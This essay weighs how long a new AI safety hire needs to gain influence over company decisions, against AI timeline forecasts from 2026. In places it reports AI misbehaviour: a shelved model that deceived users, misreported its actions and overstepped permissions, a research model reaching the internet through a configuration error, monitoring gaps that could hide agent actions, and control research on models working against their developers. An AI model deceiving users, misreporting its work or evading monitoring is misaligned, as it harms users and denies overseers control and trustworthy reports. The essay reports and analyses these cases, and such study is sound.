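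Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also credit Karnofsky with leading the rewrite, though they may have relied on his account. People often have reason to exaggerate their own influence, but Karnofsky had less than most because he expected the change to upset some of his readers and was accepting responsibility for it.

The rewrite was a major decision. Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It also turned some of the most demanding safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from theft by a hostile state, into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals it hopes to meet but doesn't guarantee.

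Karnofsky's job helped him become known across the company. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Engineers had to build filters into the systems that customers use. Other staff had to deal with customers the filters blocked by mistake, decide who should be exempt, and make sure partner companies selling the models ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky reported to the executive responsible for the policy, and teams came to him for advice about what it required of them.

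Ruth wouldn't have this advantage if she spent her first year testing models with the same six colleagues. She might earn trust sooner in a less glamorous job where other departments have to ask for her advice.

But Karnofsky was also asking for something Anthropic's leaders had good reason to want. He wrote that they saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He didn't think the company could build the safeguards those thresholds implied by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with much the same effect. Without a rewrite of the policy, the leaders might have had to choose between a very long pause and using an escape clause to carry on. An adviser needs less trust to help leaders avoid that choice than to persuade them to pause.

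Karnofsky thinks the new policy will reduce risk more than the old one did, and some of it constrains the company, which has to explain publicly why it is going ahead with a model. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive, though they still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Whoever is right, the 13 months are weak evidence of how long a newcomer would need to persuade the same leaders to give up revenue.

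His marriage to the company's president makes the figure even harder to apply to anyone else. It is also too early to know whether his influence will last. He thinks there will probably be a version 4.0, and someone else could lead it.

### From a junior post to a senior one

Johannes Heidecke's career is the closest to the one Ruth might hope for. He joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and became head of safety systems three years later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). If Ruth rose as quickly, she would run a department after about 36 months.

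Heidecke's promotions don't show how much influence he had. OpenAI's leaders may have started taking his advice in his second year, or they may have overruled him in his fifth. His predecessor, Lilian Weng, seems to have taken longer to reach the top. She joined in 2018 as a research scientist, according to Analytics India Magazine, and by mid-2024 she was one of the senior executives overseeing OpenAI's work on dangerous capabilities.

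Nanda rose much faster. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher but ended up running its interpretability team "by accident" when the lead stepped down a few months later. He attributes his success mostly to luck, and partly to a habit of saying yes to opportunities when little can go wrong. He was 26 at the time of the interview and had only an undergraduate degree. But he was already fairly well known, since he had worked at Anthropic and published some of the early results in his field.

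Although Ruth can't plan for her manager to resign at the right moment, she can make herself the obvious replacement, for example by supervising junior researchers before anyone asks her to. Nanda enjoys supervising people and says that many researchers do it only grudgingly, so Ruth might not have much competition.

Leading a research team didn't put Nanda in charge of Google's decisions about Gemini. No public record links him to any specific decision to train, release or hold back a model.

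Shah is Nanda's main example of a trusted adviser, but Nanda doesn't say when Shah had influence or which decisions he influenced, so those cells in Shah's row are empty. 80,000 Hours says Shah became involved in AI safety in 2017, among the first few per cent of people to work on it professionally. By his December 2025 interview, he had about eight years of experience in the field. If Ruth entered the field today, she would have as much experience in 2034.

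Companies can also give an outsider a senior post immediately. In early 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, responsible for testing how dangerous its models are. The work directly informs decisions about releasing models. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. OpenAI had advertised the post with a base salary of $550,000 plus equity.

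Scandinaro got the job partly because other people had left it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that OpenAI reassigned his predecessor, Aleksander Madry, in mid-2024 and gave the work to two other executives, one of whom was Weng. She later left the company. Such turnover gives experienced outsiders more chances at a senior post, but it also suggests that they may not keep it for long. OpenAI denies the report that it disbanded the preparedness team in July. No public record yet shows whether OpenAI has changed a major decision on Scandinaro's advice.

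### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People who join an AI company for safety reasons hope to influence decisions like this one, so it would be useful to know whose advice the leaders took.

The concerns came from researchers who tested the model inside the company, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. They found that it deceived users more than its predecessor did, sometimes by misstating what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays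 a *New York Times* report that also attributes the cancellation to the model's failure to meet safety standards.

None of these reports names the person who made the decision. OpenAI's 2025 rules leave such decisions to the chief executive or a delegate. RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) describes Astra as a model that OpenAI's "own safety team wouldn't clear", which suggests the team had a veto. But RedState is a conservative opinion site and offers no evidence of how the decision was made.

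Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the *Wall Street Journal*. The company evidently trusted her to speak for it, and she may well have recommended keeping the model back, but companies often ask department heads to explain decisions made by their superiors.

Jain had been in the post for only about eleven weeks. When Heidecke's departure became public in July, OpenAI made Jain interim head, under Mia Glaese, while it looked for a permanent one, according to PYMNTS and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. By late September, Rai (2026) was calling her head of safety systems, without the word "interim", in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

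Jain wasn't new to the company, however. A copy of her home page describes her as the leader of the team that trains OpenAI's models to be safe, a job she held before her promotion. The CV linked from that page was last updated in March 2023. If she joined soon after that, she had been at OpenAI for up to 42 months when it shelved the model. She had written her doctorate at MIT under Madry, who later led OpenAI's preparedness work, so at least one senior colleague could have vouched for her.

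The July reorganisation may have helped or weakened her. OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under a new vice president, by Stan's count the second time in under two years that the company had folded safety into research. A safety chief may find it harder to object to a new model if her boss is also responsible for producing new models. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Jackson Chen, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, presented the change as a way to involve safety staff earlier in launch decisions. What happened to Astra fits that account, but one decision isn't enough to confirm it.

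According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to take shortcuts when a task became difficult. But a model that tries harder to finish a task may also be more likely to go beyond what the user allowed, and Jain said there was a trade-off between the two. Someone therefore had to judge from the test results how much unauthorised behaviour was too much. The leaders either deferred to their safety staff on this or looked at the results and came to the same opinion.

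OpenAI's leaders also had unusually strong reasons to be careful that week. The company was reportedly investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (Mother Jones, *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump*, 2026). It had just apologised for hacking Australian government websites. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. OpenAI had already stopped training its most capable models, and Altman had endorsed calls for a slower pace.

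It had also released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, which gave it another new model to sell. It therefore had less to lose by holding back the next version than if that had been its only flagship, and the loss looked smaller still next to the risk of another scandal. An adviser might have won an argument in September that they would have lost in March, even if the company trusted them no more than before.

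Ruth's best reason for encouragement is the unnamed researchers who raised the concerns. They may just as well have been veterans, but if some of them had joined that year, their test results helped to stop a flagship model within months of their arrival, and no executive had to know who they were.

### Influence gained by leaving

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in a non-senior role and spent about two years there. He left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. No public record shows that he changed a decision about a model while he was there.

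Kokotajlo did affect OpenAI's policy towards its staff, but only by leaving. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. He refused, although the equity made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them in May 2024. Other former employees and the journalists also contributed to the change.

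Jacob Coxon left much sooner. According to RedState, he resigned in September 2026 after roughly four months as a researcher at Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Senator Bernie Sanders then cited him when inviting other senators to a private briefing on the dangers of AI. On the figures used for Ruth, Coxon wouldn't yet have earned his manager's trust when his warning reached the Senate.

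Public attention also brought him scrutiny. RedState reports that a communications firm with ties to the AI safety movement was working with him, though he had told a television interviewer that he had no help from third parties. The site accepts that this doesn't make his warning wrong. But it gives people who dislike the warning a reason to doubt him, and he had no long record at the company to counter those doubts.

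Safety staff who leave mainly found the work very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, according to a safety researcher who has talked to many of them. Most don't leave in protest, though others in the field count about six people who criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. One former OpenAI researcher says he left partly because he thought the leaders were untrustworthy, and not because of the company's safety policies. His account suggests that advisers also need to trust a company's leaders if they are going to stay.

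The longer Ruth takes to earn trust, the more likely it is that she or the manager who vouches for her will leave first. If a quarter of a company's safety staff leave each year, Ruth has about a 49 per cent chance of still being there after 30 months. If her manager is equally likely to leave, and the two decide independently, the chance that both are still there is about 24 per cent.

### Does outside standing shorten the wait?

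A reputation earned outside the company helps people start at a higher level. Leike and Scandinaro began as heads of their areas, while Heidecke started in a junior post and took three years to reach a similar rank. Karnofsky started as an adviser whom teams across the company consulted.

It is less clear that standing makes leaders quicker to trust someone. The 13 months Karnofsky took don't include his work before he joined Anthropic. In 2023 he helped METR develop the basic idea of a responsible scaling policy and pitch it to companies. Wiblin also notes that Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy and been its chief executive, which gave him years of practice at running a large organisation. Counting from September 2023, when Anthropic adopted its first policy, he took 29 months to change it, almost exactly as long as Leike took to get his promise.

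Two cases can agree by chance, but it seems plausible that people with an outside reputation wait less inside a company because they have already done some of the waiting elsewhere. This helps someone who has already spent five years building a reputation. Someone who hasn't would have to spend months building one first, which would leave her less time to influence the company's decisions before transformative AI arrives.

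What a hire is known for also matters. Karnofsky had helped invent the kind of policy he was rewriting, so Anthropic's leaders had direct evidence of his ability in that area. A well-known interpretability expert wouldn't have had the same advantage.

A reputation in safety also brings less influence at a company where many people have one. One informal count, made from memory, lists about 30 people at Anthropic who had already worked on technical safety elsewhere, 21 of them for several years at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A researcher who would be the best-known safety expert at a smaller company might be one of many at Anthropic.

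Keeping influence may be harder than getting it. Leike resigned ten months after the promise. Weng, Madry and Heidecke held senior safety posts at OpenAI, and by July 2026 each had left the company, moved to other work or announced a departure. Nobody has shown that they lost the leaders' trust, and some may have wanted to do something else. But the leaders could no longer consult them in those roles on the next difficult decision.

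Ruth therefore has to gain influence before the decision window closes and still have it when the important decision comes. If she earned trust after 30 months and her influence lasted only as long as Leike's, she would lose it four months before a decision made in her 44th month.

### The careers missing from the record

These nine people are not a fair sample of safety staff. Most people who fail to influence a company change teams, take another job or carry on with their research without publishing an account of it. People who succeed may also keep quiet, because discussions before a release are confidential and a leader may stop confiding in an adviser who boasts about them.

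The share of safety staff who gain influence can look much higher in public accounts than it is. Suppose 100 people join a company to influence its decisions, and five succeed. Three of those five describe their success in interviews, while five of the other 95 resign and explain why in public. Counting only the public cases would give a success rate of three in eight, or 38 per cent, when the true rate is 5 per cent.

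The public record can also understate how often people succeed, because those who do may not talk about it. If 20 of the 100 had succeeded but only one talked about it, and ten of the other 80 resigned publicly, the public record would show one success in eleven, or about 9%, when the true rate was 20%.

Among recent hires, only those who gained influence quickly can appear as successes in the table. Karnofsky took 13 months, so his success could be recorded in February 2026. If he had needed 40 months, his row would be empty until May 2028. Anyone who joined in 2025 or 2026 and will become a trusted adviser in 2029 can't be counted as a success yet either.

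The companies also differ in what they reveal. Five of the nine people worked at OpenAI, where journalists follow departures closely and several employees have criticised the company in public. The nearly empty rows for Google DeepMind may mean only that its staff say less about particular decisions. OpenAI could fill some of the gaps by publishing its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations after a year or two, with the names and starting dates of the people who shaped them. Outsiders could then see how often a new hire had changed the result.

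## How much time is left to earn trust

A company can make its most important decisions well before or well after AI reaches a particular capability, such as automating AI research. Yet people who plan careers around AI usually estimate how long they have to influence those decisions from a forecast of when AI will reach such a capability.

### Which date to count to

*Timelines to what?*, a post from the blog Multiplier, proposes measuring timelines to when people make the most important decisions, which it treats as spread over many years. People have probably made some already. They will make others just before or after someone builds an AI that could cause human extinction, and if they survive, they will still have to decide what to use AI for. Someone who treats a forecast as a deadline may wrongly conclude that nothing she does afterward will matter.

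The post's figures come from Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher. He put the chance of AI companies fully automating AI research at roughly 25 per cent by September 2028 and roughly 50 per cent by March 2031. He expected the important decisions to come later, with about 15 per cent of their total importance falling before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032, 20 per cent in 2033–2036 and 40 per cent after that.

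The post then adjusts these shares for leverage, or how much difference one person's work makes. If powerful AI comes soon, few people will have worked on its dangers, and those who do can already tell which companies, techniques and politicians will matter. The post therefore counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 only a third as heavily. After weighting and rescaling to total 100, the shares become about 44, 24, 19 and 13 per cent. The years before 2029 now have the largest share, even though the fewest important decisions fall in that period.

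The weights are guesses. The writer adapted them from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong.

### The training pauses of 2026

The leading companies are already making the kind of decision that safety staff hope to influence. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it meant to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed paused longer, while smaller runs went ahead to gather evidence that the models were safe. OpenAI said that tightening its security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

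OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

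Each pause forced OpenAI's leaders to decide what was serious enough to stop for and how much evidence they needed to restart. Anthropic's leaders face the same decisions now. The delay Amodei announced on 30 November will last at least six weeks, so it could end as early as 11 January 2027. Someone who applies to Anthropic in December is unlikely to have started by then.

A newcomer who misses one release decision may see another within a few months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, and by early December thezvi's *AI #197* was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. But the precedents from 2026 will probably influence how leaders approach later decisions.

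The pauses were also mostly about security, so they don't settle how far a company should let AI take over its research, which may be a more important decision. thezvi's *AI #193* reports that Anthropic has warned investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already passed that threshold. If she is right, Anthropic's leaders are deciding with their current advisers how to respond.

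### What the forecasts predict

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by Kokotajlo, published its estimates three times between April and November 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when the "automated coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he now thought it equally likely to arrive before or after mid-2028. Eli Lifland's median was mid-2030.

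They had changed their minds partly because of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take a person. They had thought the horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but now put it at about every four. If models can do one-day tasks and an automated coder must do one-year tasks (about 250 working days), the horizon must double eight times. That takes 44 months at the old rate and 32 at the new one, so shortening the doubling time by six weeks brings the forecast forward by a year.

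In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that their timelines had become slightly shorter by August. They had also come to prefer another method, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need. They estimated how many times as fast AI makes a company's engineers, subtracted one, and worked out how quickly the remainder doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. After one doubling they are twice as fast, and after another they are three times as fast.

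The November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is much more alarming. All of the forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's previous median for this was about 2030. Most of the group's methods put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, though one version of their main model gives February 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

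Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lifland and colleagues' own model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent, even on Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive.

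The estimate depends on choices that METR could reasonably have made differently. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier for AI than ordinary research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

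Naam thinks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts like these greatly overestimate AI. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI, which is messier than a benchmark. Between June and October, the tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so his findings and METR's could both be correct.

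People who take the danger seriously disagree about how soon it could arrive. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in AI safety still think the most extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and can vote to reverse a release, is among the most worried, so Ruth doesn't need to tell him about the danger. Speaking for himself, he said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government.

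Progress could also take much longer. In May 2026, before METR's report, Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that he plans for three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within one to four years. In the second, they automate it in the early 2030s, and very powerful AI follows more slowly, by the end of that decade, because further progress depends on building far more chips. In the third, which he thought increasingly unlikely, today's methods stop improving and progress stalls until someone finds better ones or the economy can afford much more computing power. He recalled that even Kokotajlo had put the chance of the wait lasting beyond 2050 at about 10 per cent.

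### A worked example from December 2026

Suppose Ruth starts applying for jobs in December 2026 and takes six months to get hired, starting in June 2027. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the company's staff stay each year, and that she needs 6, 18 or 48 months to earn decision-making trust. These figures are all assumptions, although the 13 and 30 months that Karnofsky and Leike took to get their decisions fall within that last range. The table compares the date she earns trust with three possible closing dates for the decision window.

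| Time to trust | Trust arrives | Window closes end of 2027 | Window closes mid-2028 | Window closes mid-2030 | Chance she is still there when trust arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | December 2027 | No time to spare | 6 months to spare | 30 months to spare | 89% |
| 18 months | December 2028 | 12 months late | 6 months late | 18 months to spare | 72% |
| 48 months | June 2031 | 42 months late | 36 months late | 12 months late | 41% |

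With Kokotajlo's April date of mid-2028, Ruth earns trust in time only if it takes her six months. With Lifland's date of mid-2030, she still earns it in time if it takes 18 months. If the window closes at the end of 2027, as the November forecast suggests it might, she earns trust just as it closes, even if it takes her only six months.

If transformative AI doesn't arrive until mid-2050, a new safety hire would earn trust at least 19 years before it does. But the chance that she would still be at the same company by then is less than 1 per cent, so she would need a reputation that she could take to other employers.

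Each month that hiring takes delays the date Ruth earns trust by a month. If hiring took a year, she would earn trust in June 2028 at the earliest, leaving no time before Kokotajlo's April date. The retention rate matters most if she earns trust slowly. If 90 per cent of staff stayed each year, her chances of still being there when she earned it would be 95, 85 and 66 per cent, from the fastest case to the slowest. If only 70 per cent stayed, they would be 84, 59 and 24 per cent.

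A pause would help a new safety hire only if it delayed the date when her window to earn trust closes, which would probably require the other leading companies to pause too. If she needed 18 months and the window would otherwise close in mid-2028, they would all have to pause for six months to give her enough time. Anthropic's delay will last a quarter as long if it ends on the earliest date.

Each closing date in the table is also too definite, because some important decisions will come after it. The shares in *Timelines to what?* allow a rough correction, if we assume that the decisions before 2029 are spread evenly across 2027 and 2028, and the later ones evenly within their periods. After adjusting for leverage, Ruth would still have about 78 per cent of her potential influence ahead of her if she earned trust in December 2027, 56 per cent in December 2028 and 41 per cent in June 2031.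 Multiplying these by her chances of still being there gives about 70, 40 and 17 per cent.

Those shares predate METR's report, and thezvi says Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. As an invented example, suppose he now moved much more of the importance forward, giving the four periods 40, 25, 15 and 20 per cent. With the same leverage weights, Ruth would have 64 per cent of her potential influence ahead of her in December 2027, 28 per cent a year later and 19 per cent in June 2031. The change lowers her share by 14 percentage points if she needs six months to earn trust, 28 if she needs 18 months and 22 if she needs 48.

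Ruth's job could also change while she still has time to earn trust. If her company comes to prefer AI systems to even the best human researchers, it may no longer need her to test its models, and she would lose her main way of showing her ability. The company's leaders would still have to decide whether to trust those systems' output. They might want a human adviser for that, but they would probably choose someone they already trusted.

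### Career capital when time is short

Todd also thinks people should measure the time they have left by when they can have the most impact, rather than by when AI reaches a particular capability. For someone focused on AI, he told The Cognitive Revolution, those years are probably the ones just before and after human-level AI, though important work could continue for another 10 or 15 years if progress is slower. He thinks everyone should plan at least five or ten years ahead. He would give career capital less weight when a person has less time, but he wouldn't ignore it. Someone who spends a year becoming 20 per cent more productive makes up for the lost year in four or five years.

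Suppose a person trains for *t* years, producing nothing, and then works at 1 + *g* times her old rate. She breaks even after *H* years, where (*H* − *t*)(1 + *g*) = *H*, so *H* = *t*(1 + *g*)/*g*. For one year of training and a 20 per cent gain, *H* is six years, including the year of training. That is slightly longer than Todd's estimate, but she would break even sooner if she did some work while training. With a 50 per cent gain she breaks even after three years, and if her output doubles, after two. Todd says many people could gain more than 20 per cent, for instance by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

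The formula treats every year as equally valuable, and the answer can change if some years matter more. In an example in *Timelines to what?*, a student considers a two-year master's degree that would make her 40 per cent more effective from 2029 to 2036. She would break even over the seven years to the end of 2033. If the periods up to 2036 are weighted by Greenblatt's shares of decision importance, the degree is slightly better. Without it, she works through periods worth 15, 25 and 20 points, a total of 60. With it, she misses the first 15 points, but being 40 per cent more effective raises the remaining 45 to 63. After the adjustment for leverage, the totals are 87 points without the degree and about 60 with it, so she should start work immediately.

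Earning trust differs from earning a degree because Ruth can do useful work in the meantime. If she tests models for 18 months before anyone senior asks her advice, that testing is still useful. Todd's argument is therefore stronger for a job that builds trust than for time spent out of work.

It might still be worth it for a junior person to build a reputation first. Suppose she would need 48 months to earn trust if she joined now, but only 18 if she first spent a year publishing good safety research. Even after that year and six months of hiring, she would earn trust in December 2029 rather than June 2031, because the research cuts the time she needs after joining by 30 months. If the window closes in mid-2030, she would be in time only if she published first, but if it closes in 2028, she would be late either way.

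A senior person has already done much of this preparation. If she could earn trust within six months, preparing for another year would delay it from December 2027 to December 2028, and the extra preparation could shorten the six-month wait by six months at most. Todd's argument gives her a reason to apply now, unless her reputation is in a field that the company's leaders don't connect with the decisions she wants to influence.

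### Whether short timelines deserve more weight

A person can't prepare equally for every date when transformative AI might arrive, and many people focus on short timelines because they expect to make the most difference there. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, argues that this focus is often right for people who can do direct work immediately, but not for everyone. It compares three worlds in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

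The note separates preventing an AI takeover from improving the future if no takeover happens. The value of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without one. Forethought estimates that such a future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, partly because faster progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. If the difference is 50 per cent and both dates are equally likely, cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world is worth as much as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 world. Someone who could achieve the former should give the earlier date more attention only if she could cut the risk by more than 1.5 points there.

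Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now might well focus on the possibility that transformative AI arrives in 2027, because people who already understand the problem would then be scarce. Funders should probably concentrate on arrival in 2035, since money is easier to spend well with more time. People who mainly want to improve a future in which AI doesn't take over, for instance by preventing humans from using AI to stage a coup, probably have the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away.

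This weakens the calculation in *Timelines to what?* but doesn't overturn it. The threefold weight for the years before 2029 reflects how much a person can reduce the risk, but not how good the future would be afterwards. If we cut the weight to two to allow for Forethought's 50 per cent, the share of her potential influence that comes before 2029 drops from 44 to 34 per cent, which is still the largest of the four shares.

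A senior safety researcher who could earn trust in months is close to the kind of person Forethought has in mind. She has good reason to plan for 2027 and 2028, and to choose the company whose leaders already know her work. A junior researcher who would need four years to earn trust can't be a trusted adviser in 2027 or 2028, however much weight she gives those years. But she has less reason to think a plan for the 2030s is wasted, because Forethought's longer timelines leave more room for people who are still learning.

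thezvi warns against both a plan that assumes there is more time than this and a plan that fails if 2027 passes without the crucial events. For a junior person, that favours work that is useful before anyone trusts her with a decision, such as building safeguards that the head of safety can put into the next model. If the window closes in 2028, she will have helped with a few models. If it is still open in June 2031, the leaders will have four years of her work to judge her by.

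## Joining late compared with working outside

Ruth could do much of the work that comes before anyone trusts her with a decision outside an AI company. Rogero, who tells engineers not to join one, suggests alternatives. He thinks policy and technical governance are the most urgent and neglected problems, and for people interested in them he lists Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, his own institute, the research organisations RAND and Palisade, the American standards agency NIST, and government institutes that study AI safety. For people who prefer to stay in machine learning, he suggests the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and research groups such as Redwood, Timaeus, Simplex and ARC. He adds that anyone an AI company would hire as a machine learning researcher is probably already good enough to do high-quality research elsewhere.

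Shah disagrees about where the work matters most. He told Wiblin that safety teams inside companies probably have more effect than anyone else on the technical steps that make AI safer. He leads one of those teams, but the claim is plausible, since only a company's staff can change its models. Still, it doesn't show that one more person would do more good inside than outside. If 500 people worked on safety inside the companies and 50 equally effective people worked outside, the insiders would have ten times as much effect in total, but Ruth would add the same amount in either place.

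Shah was also talking about technical work. If he had to change careers, one of his top two choices would be finding ways to speed up AI governance. He expects AI to speed up safety research about as much as capabilities research, but he is much less sure that governments will use it to speed up their own work.

### What insiders learn first

A job at an AI company would give Ruth information that outsiders get later or never. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris tries to estimate the size of this advantage. He compares the private information that normally comes with a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic with a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know *n* months from now. He then asks what value of *n* would make the two equally useful, counting only information that helps him make AI go well. His median guess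 is 2.5 months. The company staff he asked gave a similar median, though he would like somebody to do a proper survey.

The figure is small because Shlegeris thinks the companies have few secrets that matter for safety. The most important ones concern how they train models to behave well and how they prevent misuse. For example, outsiders know very little about how companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Employees can also see how their leaders react to evidence that a model is misbehaving. These reactions aren't secret, but Shlegeris finds them hard to judge from outside, and Ruth would learn from them whether trust was worth seeking at that company.

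Shlegeris puts early knowledge of models' capabilities second. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model, and it kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. Competition has since pushed companies to release models sooner. He cares least about secret algorithms. Models with public weights aren't far behind the best private ones, and most of what people know about misalignment doesn't depend on those algorithms.

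An employee doesn't see everything at her own company either, and she has to wait for news of its rivals like everyone else. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee closes more than half the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

But few outsiders are as well connected as he is. He constantly talks to company staff and hears a lot of gossip, so a graduate who knows nobody at the companies would learn more by joining than he would. The estimate also covers only information. 80,000 Hours points out that employees may get stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators for their research.

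METR's report on Anthropic suggests that 2.5 months may now be too low. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, these models rule out the argument that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, which someone who looked only at public models could still make. Even Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris, had expected a much smaller speed-up than METR found. But thezvi also notes that people at the companies had been saying publicly for some time that the situation was grim, and that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. An outsider who believed them would have been less surprised.

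Shlegeris expects the advantage to shrink at first and then perhaps grow a lot. A company whose own AI has put it well ahead would be under less pressure to release its models, and the gossip might stop. Each month would also matter more, because if models improve twice as fast, 2.5 months brings as much change as five months used to.

Suppose the company changes its training methods in March in a way that makes Ruth's project pointless. If she works there, she can drop the project at once. If she works outside, she may carry on until the middle of May. If that happens once a year, she loses about a fifth of her time by working outside.

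An official can learn things that neither of them would. Shlegeris mentions a California law that requires companies to report on the risks of models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. Someone reading those reports could compare several companies, but would see only what each chose to write down.

### Reaching decision makers from outside

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind's safety team is much better placed than any outsider to get a technique into Gemini. The team knows what the product staff care about, including some tests that aren't public, and it can work on the model directly. He therefore thinks outsiders should aim to produce work convincing enough that a company's safety team will spend time strengthening the evidence.

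He advises them to talk to the company's staff throughout a project, as METR and Redwood do, because it is harder to get people's attention once the research is finished. Nanda suggests starting with somebody who joined his team in the past year, although outsiders often assume they have to reach the most senior person. Shah has little time to help, but a recent hire may have more, knows enough to give useful advice, and can take promising work to Nanda.

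A newcomer can thus be useful to outsiders because she is not yet busy. But an outsider's result still has to go through more people to reach the product team. If it must go through one more person than Ruth's would, and each person passes on half of what they receive, it is half as likely to get there.

Some outside research does influence how a company thinks about safety. When Wiblin asked which outside research had been most useful to DeepMind, Shah chose a nonprofit's work on testing whether a company's safeguards would hold if its model were working against the company. DeepMind already planned to monitor its models, but the research changed how Shah thinks about judging whether the monitoring works. He expects that, in the medium term, DeepMind will rely on this kind of argument to show that Gemini is safe for its own staff to use.

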